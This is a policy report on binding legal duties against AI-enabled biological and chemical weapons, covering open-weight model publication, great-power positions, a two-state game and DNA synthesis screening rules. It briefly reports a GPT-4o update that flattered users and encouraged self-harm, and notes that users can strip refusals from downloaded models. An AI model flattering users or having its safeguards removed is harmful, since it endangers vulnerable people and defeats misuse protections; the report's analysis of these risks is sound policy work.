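# Binding duties against AI-enabled biological and chemical weapons in a world of open-weight models

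## What are open-weight models and binding misuse obligations?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds to a request. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own computers and alter it. A binding misuse obligation is a legal duty meant to stop people from using a technology for a prohibited purpose, in this case making a biological or chemical weapon. The duty can fall on states, or on the companies and individuals under their jurisdiction.

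Governments could require a license to publish the weights of powerful models, or forbid publication entirely. Such a weight restriction would have to cover every country with a capable developer, because weights published in one country can be used anywhere. States whose companies publish powerful models are unlikely to accept it. The main candidates for duties that would reduce misuse while still allowing publication are checks at a later step, such as the purchase of synthetic DNA or of a chemical precursor; a requirement to test models for hazards before release; and rules that punish anyone who knowingly helps to make a weapon, whatever tools they use.

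### Weights, and why publication is final

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts. Training produces a set of files, and anyone who has them can use the model without the developer's consent or knowledge.

Developers choose how much of a model to share, and at one extreme a company keeps it entirely to itself. Most people use AI through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. In both cases the weights stay on servers the developer controls, and the customer receives only answers. An open-weight developer puts the weights on a public site for download. A few developers also release the training data and code, with no limits on use.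 Only those models are fully open source, though people often use "open source" for any model with public weights.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that the most important boundary for control is whether the public can download a model. If users can reach a model only through an interface, its developer can update safety filters, watch for patterns of abuse, revoke a customer's access or switch the model off. This control let OpenAI return to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that episode with the release of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not have reversed because it had published the model's weights. People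 were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face.

Governments can use the same control over a hosted model. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), describes a US order of 12 June 2026 that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling access to two of them (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026). About two weeks later, the government relaxed the controls and the company restored Fable 5 worldwide (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Had Anthropic published the weights beforehand, the order could have stopped the company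 from distributing them further, but it could not have retrieved copies that others had already downloaded.

Hosting sites can still remove a dangerous model from their listings. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misusers but a weak one against a motivated person, who can look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Users who hold the weights can also remove the refusals that a developer builds into a model, and Casper and colleagues conclude that the available protections can at best make removal laborious. One altered copy can then circulate among many users. The developer cannot see who is using the model or for what, cut anyone off, or make anyone install a corrected version.

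How much this helps an attacker depends partly on the size of the model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and adapt, so they expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Models that are cheap to run also take less effort to repurpose.

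The loss of control is also the source of the benefits. Researchers can examine an open-weight model directly and check its developer's claims, a hospital can run one without sending patient records to an outside company, and speakers of a language that commercial developers neglect can adapt one for themselves. Bengio and colleagues accept that such benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. They describe judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that already posed by existing models and other sources. They acknowledge that under this method, a series of releases that each add an acceptable risk can add up to a large increase that nobody approved.

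*Beyond the Binary* (2026) is stricter. It argues that developers should release weights in tiers, according to testable safety criteria, and should not release a model at all if they cannot do so safely. This is a coherent standard for a single responsible company, but as a global rule it depends on every other capable developer holding back as well, and there is little time to arrange that. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones. Downloadable models will probably match today's best hosted models before diplomats have agreed on a text.

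### What makes a duty binding

Much of what AI companies do about weapons risk is voluntary. Many have published safety policies that promise particular safeguards if a model crosses a stated level of capability. Zhang notes that the effectiveness of these policies is largely untested and that it is unclear whether companies would follow them under pressure. A company can also rewrite its own policy. Breaching a binding duty, by contrast, is against the law, although many binding duties go unenforced. States can create binding duties by treaty, through a UN Security Council decision, or by passing parallel national laws.

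A treaty binds only the states that join it. Governments negotiate a text, sign it, and then ratify it by confirming their consent under their own constitutions. This process can be very slow. Negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) began in 1980 and the treaty entered into force in 1997, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance*. Almost every state has joined, but Israel has signed without ratifying, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. Treaties can also let members leave. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) allows a state to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

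The Security Council can bind states that have signed no agreement on the subject. Under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, the Council may determine that a threat to the peace exists and decide what measures states must take in response. All UN members have agreed in advance to carry out its decisions, and their Charter obligations prevail over any conflicting international agreement. Lawyers dispute whether any court can review such a decision; Chatham House, the London policy institute, concludes that states must treat it as valid unless a court takes up the matter. The obstacle is passing a decision, which requires votes from nine of the Council's fifteen members and no veto from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States).

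When those five agree, the Council can move much faster than a treaty conference. US President George W. Bush proposed a resolution on weapons of mass destruction and non-state actors in 2003. The permanent members negotiated a draft for months, and the Council adopted it in April 2004. The faster route had less legitimacy. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, an account by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, records Indonesia's unease about a fifteen-member body legislating for the world.

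National laws need no international agreement. Each country writes its own rules, which bind companies and individuals directly and can take effect as soon as its legislature or executive acts. The US order to Anthropic was a national measure. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, a regional law, both require developers to document and disclose how they manage risk. But countries have no obligation to each other to pass or keep such laws, and a supplier or developer in a country without one faces no duty.

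In practice the routes converge, because a state that accepts an international duty to control private conduct usually has to carry it out through national law. The treaty or Council decision also gives other states legal grounds to complain if the state never passes that law.

Three existing instruments already work in this way:

- **The BWC**, which opened for signature in 1972, prohibits states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons and from helping anyone else to do so. It also requires each member to take the national measures needed to prevent these acts on its territory. It has 189 parties, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, but no inspectorate; a state that suspects a breach can ask the Security Council to investigate.
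- **The CWC**, which opened for signature in 1993, bans chemical weapons and required members to destroy the ones they had. It does have inspectors. They belong to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, or OPCW, which has 193 member states and reports that all declared stockpiles are now gone.
- **Resolution 1540**, the result of the 2003 proposal, obliges every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state actors. The Council adopted it unanimously under Chapter VII, and the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance* describes it as filling a gap in international law on terrorists' access to such weapons.

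None of these texts mentions AI. This omission creates no loophole for a person who makes a prohibited weapon with a model's help, because the texts all prohibit acts and contain little about the tools used.

### From knowledge to use

Broadly, anyone who wants a biological or chemical weapon needs knowledge, a design, materials, a way to produce the weapon and a way to use it. AI is most directly relevant to the first two, because a model can gather and explain scattered scientific information and suggest designs. It can also help with production by giving advice when laboratory work goes wrong, but it cannot supply materials or equipment. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts still regard equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures as serious barriers for novices. They also report mixed evidence on uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a model than with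 other available means.

The candidate duties act at different points on the line and fall on different people.

| Duty | Where it acts | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard evaluation before release | Knowledge and design, before any user has the model | Model developers |
| Downstream control points | Mainly materials | Suppliers of synthetic DNA, makers of machines that produce it, sellers of chemical precursors |
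| Conduct-based rules | Every step, including attempts | Anyone who knowingly takes part |

Hazard evaluation means testing whether a model could materially help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Developers of open-weight models need to do this before release, because they cannot repair a model once its weights are published. Bengio and colleagues add that the tests must account for what users may later do to the weights. A duty to test and report the results leaves developers free to publish, but a duty to pass the test before publishing is a weight restriction for every model that fails.

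Some controls apply downstream of the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and the customers who place them. The company doing the screening does not need to know whether a customer consulted a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook. Screening therefore complements open weights well, since losing the ability to monitor a model or having its refusals removed does not directly weaken the check. However, it stops only customers who have to go through it, and they can avoid it by ordering from a supplier outside the scheme.

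Conduct-based rules apply whether a model is hosted or open-weight, and they place no duties on a developer who publishes in good faith. They work by deterring misuse and by allowing police to act on preparations before anyone has produced a weapon. Open weights make early police action harder, because a company that hosts a model may hold records of a suspect's requests, but investigators have to find evidence elsewhere if the suspect ran a downloaded copy at home.

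### Language models and biological design tools

AI here covers two different kinds of software. A general language model, the kind behind a chat application, learns mainly from text and can discuss almost any subject. It matters for weapons because it makes existing expertise easier to obtain. A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as the sequences and structures of proteins, and can identify or classify biological material or propose new designs. Chemists have similar tools. Many of the resulting designs fail in laboratory tests, so the tools speed up a skilled person's work more than they replace the skill.

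The distinction is becoming less sharp because developers are adding chat interfaces to design software, and AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by operating other programs) can now run specialised tools for users. Bengio and colleagues find little research on how much this helps people without training. Experts still disagree over whether AI mainly helps novices get started or makes existing experts more efficient. This matters for the choice of duty, since an expert may need no help from a language model but still benefit from a design tool.

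Safeguards on specialised biological tools lag behind those on general models. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools that found safeguards of any kind on only 3%. In another survey, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. A testing duty confined to general-purpose language models would therefore miss biological tools that are already public and mostly lack safeguards. DNA screening could still catch some of what these tools produce, if screeners can recognise dangerous designs that nobody has seen before.

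## Why do the great powers resist limits on model weights?

China, the United States and France all have capable AI developers, and their governments promote open-weight models for reasons of trade, influence and independence that have little to do with weapons. A treaty limiting model weights would require each of them to give up something it values for protection against a harm that its rivals' models could cause anyway.

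### What China gains

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, has directed that China build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026). China promoted the same policy to other governments in its Global AI Governance Action Plan, which it presented in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan proposed cross-border open-source communities and the free flow of non-sensitive technical resources, which lets Beijing withhold resources it considers sensitive.

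Releasing open models suits a country that is short of computing power. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, so Chinese developers cannot easily win by training the largest model. In *Two Loops* (2026), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, describes another way to compete. Cheap open models spread through Chinese factories, logistics networks and robots, and developers use the real-world data from these deployments to improve their models. The Commission thinks this data could become an advantage that American developers of closed models cannot easily copy, even if their models keep scoring higher on benchmarks.

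Free downloads also win users and goodwill abroad. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee sees this as a way to lock users in. It quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining low-cost exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", and it notes that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Both American bodies want Congress to respond to China, so their accounts of Chinese motives deserve some caution. But even a government that only wanted to help poorer countries would lose from a rule against publishing weights.

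### What the United States gains

The US government wants American open models to become global standards, a position that Chinese models are winning. In the section of *America's AI Action Plan* headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI" (July 2025; reprinted with commentary in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models*), the White House argued that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. It also cited their benefits to startups, researchers and organisations with sensitive data. It left the decision to publish a model with the developer.

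Some officials had worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge, and Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the plan's support for open models unexpected. The White House separately directed NIST, the government's standards agency, to test Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party positions, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

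American companies have organised to defend the publication of model weights. More than 200 companies and organisations, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July that warns against "premature restrictions on open models". Anthropic did not sign. The signatories concede that developers lose control of a model once they release it, but argue that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that become more valuable when models are cheap. The letter is therefore weak evidence about safety, but it shows how much opposition a restriction on weights would meet in Washington.

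Official support for open-weight AI has limits. In August 2026 the White House left it off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). Congress has taken more interest. On 20 November the Republican chairs of the two House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the results of their seven-month investigation. They compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment, which Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. They argue that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower because a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

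The chairs make 12 recommendations, Smalley reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (The Record, 2026). They want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want companies to have an "AI bill of materials" and call for an American open-weight initiative. These measures would limit who uses Chinese models while encouraging American developers to publish more model weights. The chairs complain that businesses must choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026).

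### What France and the EU gain

France is home to Mistral, a leading AI company known for its open-weight models. European firms that can download and run a model themselves also depend less on American and Chinese suppliers. While the European Union was negotiating its AI Act in late 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the most capable general-purpose models. The final Act does bind the developers of such models, but it exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

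France hosted an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the closing declaration had 64 signatories, not including the United States or the United Kingdom, and endorsed open-source AI for the public without addressing the particular problems of advanced models. Five months later, the EU issued a voluntary code of practice that advises developers of both open and closed models to take core safety measures before release. Mistral reportedly committed to it. The EU has put more duties on developers than the United States has, but still lets them publish model weights.

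Europe's economic gain from open-weight AI is poorly measured. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2021 European Commission study that valued broader open initiatives at €65–95 billion a year for the EU economy, but acknowledges that research on open-weight AI in particular is scarce.

### How many people use open models, and how far they trail

Public rankings give a partial picture of how widely open-weight models are used, because nobody can count the users of a file that anyone may copy. When *Two Loops* appeared, The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead* reported that models from Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and other Chinese firms dominated worldwide usage rankings on Hugging Face and on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

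The House investigation obtained details from inside companies that use Chinese models. These models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls daily, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers, so sales figures don't include this use.

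Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary with what people measure. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 study by the research group Epoch AI that found a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year in early 2026. In written testimony to the House Select Committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood said that China's frontier AI was generally considered about seven months behind America's. This gap between countries is a rough guide to the gap between open and closed models, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest American models are closed.

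The lag can be shorter in a single field. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's September 2026 report that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, performed comparably to Mythos Preview in cybersecurity tests. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release. This does not show that open models have caught up equally fast in biology or chemistry.

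A country can achieve less alone when rival developers are only months behind. A government that stopped its developers from publishing model weights would delay the spread of a capability only until a rival's developer published a similar model, and its companies would lose users in the meantime.

### What happened when governments tried to control weights

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to study models with public weights. In July 2024, NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks and collect evidence, but not to restrict publication for now. It did not rule out restrictions if the evidence changed.

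The Commerce Department went further in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models to most countries. The rule exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open one, so each strong open release would have freed some closed models from control. The department, by then under President Trump, rescinded the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

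Later American measures have also not restricted the publication of model weights. The June 2026 order to Anthropic concerned models that the company hosted. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the White House decided in August to exempt open models from its plan for voluntary government testing before release. The exemption covers American models and may lapse for any whose capabilities jump, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026). As of mid-October, Washington had not banned Chinese open-weight models either, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

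China has come closer to licensing weights. Its commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in mid-2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones, according to the Reuters report *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had already proposed a tiered system in which developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technologies would face security reviews, and the most sensitive frontier models would be withheld from public release or kept in China.

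On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Their notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), took comments until 15 November and required companies to register exports in the meantime. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported that the draft would restrict the export of models with more than 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The draft would also ban the export of large models trained on what China classes as "core data", according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

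The ministry's spokesperson cited the danger of non-state actors acquiring such technology as one reason for the controls. But *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports that the spokesperson also promised to regulate open releases lightly. Technology already released as open source falls outside the draft, and future open releases would receive automatic licences, granted almost as soon as a company files. Two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, completed registration and obtained open-source rights within a week of the announcement, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster.

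If the ministries adopt the draft, China will have a legal means of stopping the publication of a very large model, because publication will require a licence even if approval is automatic. Its stated policy will be not to use this power in ordinary cases. The draft is a national export rule, so Beijing would owe other states nothing under it and could relax it at any time.

### A two-state game

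A simple game shows how two states can both choose to publish model weights and end up worse off than if neither had. Suppose publishing gains a state 3 units in sales, influence and research. Each state's release also does 2 units of harm to each of the two states, because criminals in either country can download the model and misuse it. The numbers are illustrative. Each cell gives state A's result, then state B's.

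| | B publishes | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A publishes** | −1, −1 | 1, −2 |
| **A withholds** | −2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B publishes, A gets −1 by publishing (3 − 2 − 2) and −2 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets 1 by publishing and 0 by withholding. Publishing is a dominant strategy for both states, meaning that each does better by publishing whatever the other does. Both therefore publish and get −1 each, although each would have got 0 if both had withheld.

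A treaty against publishing model weights could bring both states' payoffs to 0, but each state would gain 1 by publishing while the other complied, and nobody could recall the published weights afterwards.

Now suppose both states publish model weights and are considering a downstream duty, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Each state that adopts the duty reduces the harm to each state by 1 unit, since an attack stopped in one country cannot spread to the other, but only the adopting state bears the cost.

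| Cost of the duty | Neither adopts | One adopts (adopter, other) | Both adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | −1, −1 | −0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **1.5** | −1, −1 | −1.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

If the duty costs 0.5, each state adopts it without a treaty, because it gains 1 at home. Both end at 0.5, which is better than if neither had published. If the duty costs 1.5, a state that acts alone falls from −1 to −1.5, so neither adopts it. An agreement that binds both leaves each at −0.5, half a unit better off than without the duty. A binding agreement is therefore useful here only if the duty costs between 1 and 2. Below 1, states will adopt the duty on their own, and above 2 it is not worth its cost even when both comply.

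States would still be tempted to cheat on the more expensive duty, since quietly dropping it would raise a state's payoff from −0.5 to 0. That temptation is smaller than the one created by a treaty against publication, and the state can resume the duty later. On these numbers, though, a treaty against publication that everyone obeyed would give each state 0, which is better than the −0.5 under the expensive duty. The argument for the duty therefore depends on states being more willing to accept and comply with it than with the treaty.

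The results depend heavily on the size of the harm. If each release did less than 1.5 units of harm to each state, both states would gain when both published, and there would be no dilemma. If each release did more than 3 units, a state would lose from its own release and would hold back even without a treaty. A real government would have to estimate this harm. Because a biological attack may be very unlikely but enormously destructive, officials who agree on the facts could still disagree about which range they are in.

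The game also assumes that a second release does as much harm as the first. If the second model offers attackers nothing new, it adds almost no risk, and both states end at 1 by publishing. Other simplifications also matter, because real states differ in how much they gain and suffer, they deal with each other repeatedly, and third countries can publish. The game assumes that a downstream duty removes 1 unit of harm, but nobody has measured the actual amount.

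### Four tests for a duty

The policies and the game suggest four tests of whether these governments could accept a duty.

1. **It leaves publication free.** All three governments have policies that favour open models, and publishing is the dominant choice in the game. A duty that takes this choice away has to overcome both.
2. **It burdens rivals equally.** Suspicion is high on both sides. Chinese experts described the House inquiry as a political effort to curb Chinese models that would raise American companies' costs, in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), while the House chairs accuse Chinese developers of copying American ones. In the game, a state that had to pay 2.5 for the duty would refuse it, however little its rival paid.
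3. **Other states can check it without access to weights.** Companies and governments guard unpublished weights closely. Chinese officials have discussed making leaks of proprietary AI technology a national security offence, and neither country is likely to let the other's inspectors examine its best models. Records of sales, tests and prosecutions are less sensitive.
4. **States can carry it out through national law.** The people and companies that a duty has to reach already answer to national regulators and courts. States can start sooner if they do not have to build an international agency first.

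These tests measure political acceptability. A duty could pass all of them and still prevent very few attacks.

Restricting model weights limits free publication by definition. It would also affect rivals unequally, because China's leading developers rely on publication more than America's do. Verification and enforcement are smaller obstacles. Anyone can see that a developer has posted a model, though deciding beforehand whether it is dangerous enough to withhold requires testing it. States could enforce a restriction through their existing export laws.

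### The case for restricting some weights

Some capabilities may be too dangerous to publish, even if governments would find publication convenient. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. An equally capable open-weight model would reach the public without reliable safeguards of this kind. If open models trail closed ones by less than a year, some have probably reached that level already, and a restriction could now apply only to more capable models.

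The signatories of the industry letter argue that defenders need access to the same capabilities as attackers. This argument is most persuasive in cybersecurity, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and then fix it. Defending against a new disease means developing, making and distributing vaccines or treatments, which takes far longer than repairing software. Open models may help with that work, but the attacker has a longer head start than in cybersecurity.

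China and the United States have both accepted that some AI technology should not cross borders. China's draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code. In the House Select Committee on China's *The US Must Win the AI Race*, Moolenaar described weights as the most "weaponizable" part of an AI system and proposed training all frontier models in the United States to keep their weights under American jurisdiction. He also wants an American open-weight initiative, which is compatible with that proposal only if the United States does not publish its most dangerous models. A narrow agreement could build on this. If neither country intends to publish its most dangerous models, both would give up little by promising each other not to.

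Such an agreement would need a criterion for which models to forbid, and size is a poor one. China's 2-trillion-parameter limit would miss specialised biological tools, which are far smaller. Dangerous capabilities would be a more accurate criterion, but developers and governments would have to agree on the tests and apply them before each release. The agreement would also need to include every country close to the frontier.

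Even a leaky restriction might buy some months, which would be valuable if governments used them to strengthen checks on materials.

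## Can states be bound to screen orders for synthetic DNA?

The most developed check on materials is synthesis screening, in which a company that makes DNA or RNA to order examines the request and the customer before shipping. Laboratories order these nucleic acids, which are chains of units called nucleotides, online for vaccine development, diagnostics and basic research. A harmful design on a computer cannot infect anyone until somebody turns it into physical material, so *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) treats synthesis as the key point for intercepting misuse.

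No treaty specifically obliges states to make their suppliers screen orders. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to a few companies that started checking orders in the early 2000s, partly so that any later government rules would be well reasoned. In December 2006 a US advisory board recommended common screening standards, federal funding tied to the use of compliant suppliers, and international coordination. The government preferred voluntary guidance, which it could update more easily than a law, and published it in 2010. By then, five companies had founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members follow a shared screening protocol.

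### How screening works

A supplier first checks an order with software that compares the requested sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. How much this catches depends on the database. The simplest systems check only for sequences unique to pathogens that the law already regulates, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). Others also check for genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity, and the most advanced try to predict what a sequence would do, whatever organism it came from.

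Rules usually set a minimum length for the sequences that suppliers must check. Short sequences are more likely to resemble a dangerous one by chance, so a lower minimum leads to more false alarms and more staff time. An earlier US framework, published in 2024, was to set the minimum at 200 nucleotides and lower it to 50 in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

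The supplier also verifies the customer, confirming at least who they are, which institution they belong to and where the material is going. For a riskier order, it may ask for a licence or contact the institution's biosafety officer. Zakaria and colleagues find that the criteria for a legitimate customer are often qualitative and open to interpretation, so two suppliers can reach different conclusions about the same person.

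A match in the database does not show bad intent, because vaccine and diagnostic test developers have good reasons to order such material. A trained reviewer therefore checks flagged orders and questions the customer if necessary. This is expensive, and the falling price of DNA has left less revenue per order to pay for it. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed replacing human review with an automatic comparison against a preselected list, which was faster and cheaper but less comprehensive. Epstein and colleagues report that critics considered the proposal weaker than many companies' existing practice, and that its proponents withdrew it within months.

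If the doubts remain, the supplier refuses the order and reports it to the authorities. It also keeps records of the orders it fills, so investigators can trace material later even if nothing looked suspicious at the time. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), extends these steps to customers. A laboratory that passes a sequence of concern to someone else should verify the recipient and record the transfer.

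Benchtop synthesizers complicate a duty to screen orders because they make DNA or RNA in the buyer's own laboratory. The manufacturer can check who buys the machine, but no supplier sees what the owner later makes with it, so any check on that use has to be built into the machine.

### Screening and the four tests

A screening duty falls on suppliers and buyers of genetic material, so it leaves AI developers free to publish model weights. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the latest US policy does not necessarily place compliance duties on the developers of biological design tools or of the AI models behind them.

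The result is more mixed on equal burdens. China and the United States both have large DNA manufacturers, and some in each country already screen orders. But nearly all the independent companies that sell screening services are American, and Mehta and Hopkins want tax incentives and export credits to help them sell abroad. China could reasonably object to a rule that made its suppliers send their customers' orders through American software. One existing alternative is the Common Mechanism, a screening tool from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). IBBIS developed it with experts from four continents and based it in Switzerland to avoid association with any one country's system.

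Other states could check compliance without seeing anyone's model weights. They could read a public list of certified suppliers, ask for audit results or place test orders. Companies would resist handing over full records because orders contain trade secrets. DNA synthesis machines in private laboratories would also be harder to inspect than commercial suppliers.

States can carry out the duty through national law alone, since suppliers are ordinary companies that regulators can license, audit and fine. However, many governments have no policy on screening and no office responsible for it.

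Cost does not seem to be the main obstacle. Zakaria and colleagues cite studies for the UK and the EU in which the expected cost of doing nothing substantially exceeded the cost of screening. Zakaria led the EU study, and some of the co-authors work for organisations that provide screening tools, so this evidence is not fully independent. If the estimates are right, screening resembles the cheap duty in the two-state game, which each state adopts without a treaty because the domestic benefits are enough to justify it.

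Yet neither the UK nor the EU has a binding rule in force. The game treats each state as a single decision-maker, but suppliers pay for screening while the public receives most of the protection. A supplier that skips the checks can charge less and deliver faster. The game also assumes that a state that adopts the duty stops attacks prepared on its territory, but a buyer there can order from a supplier abroad. Both problems give governments a reason to act together even when screening is worth its cost.

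### The American policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6. An executive order of May 2025 had called for it within 90 days, so it arrived 15 months late. It replaces the 2024 framework, which also tied screening to federal research money but relied largely on suppliers' own statements that they complied.

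U.S. policy places the main duty on the buyer, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must run orders of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

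Under the policy, NIST writes the screening standards and maintains both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It also red-teams screeners and suppliers, which means posing as an adversary to see whether their safeguards work. This testing matters because independent tests have shown that suppliers' screening can fail.

Suppose a university laboratory with a federal grant orders a gene 900 nucleotides long. The supplier verifies the customer and sends the sequence to its screener. If nothing matches, the supplier makes and ships the gene and files the record. If something matches, the screener reports the order to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier investigates and reports any concern it cannot resolve. If the laboratory instead uses a new benchtop machine, the machine must block the job until a verified screener authorises it. The 2024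 framework covered the sale of such machines but did not require them to block unauthorised jobs. NSTM-6 allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

Violations can cost a recipient its funding immediately and make it ineligible for federal money for up to five years. Compliance also affects payment decisions under the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control purchasing centrally.

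The requirements phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of coverage in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy and expected it to make misuse harder, though he found some of its key wording vague.

### What the policy leaves out

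Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier, whether or not it screens orders. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The share of synthetic DNA bought without federal funding could be larger or smaller, because pharmaceutical companies and contract manufacturers are among the biggest buyers and much of what they order has nothing to do with pathogens.

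The White House asked agencies to implement the policy in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but NTI points out that it provided no way to enforce this. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone. One that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut competitors that do. Esvelt hopes companies will extend screening to all their customers, since a skilled individual acting alone is unlikely to be working on a federal grant.

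Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raised the problem of benchtop machines that laboratories already own. The new requirements apply to new machines, while the older ones remain in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back but does not require them to. A mandatory recall would be expensive, and someone would first have to find every machine, including those that have changed hands.

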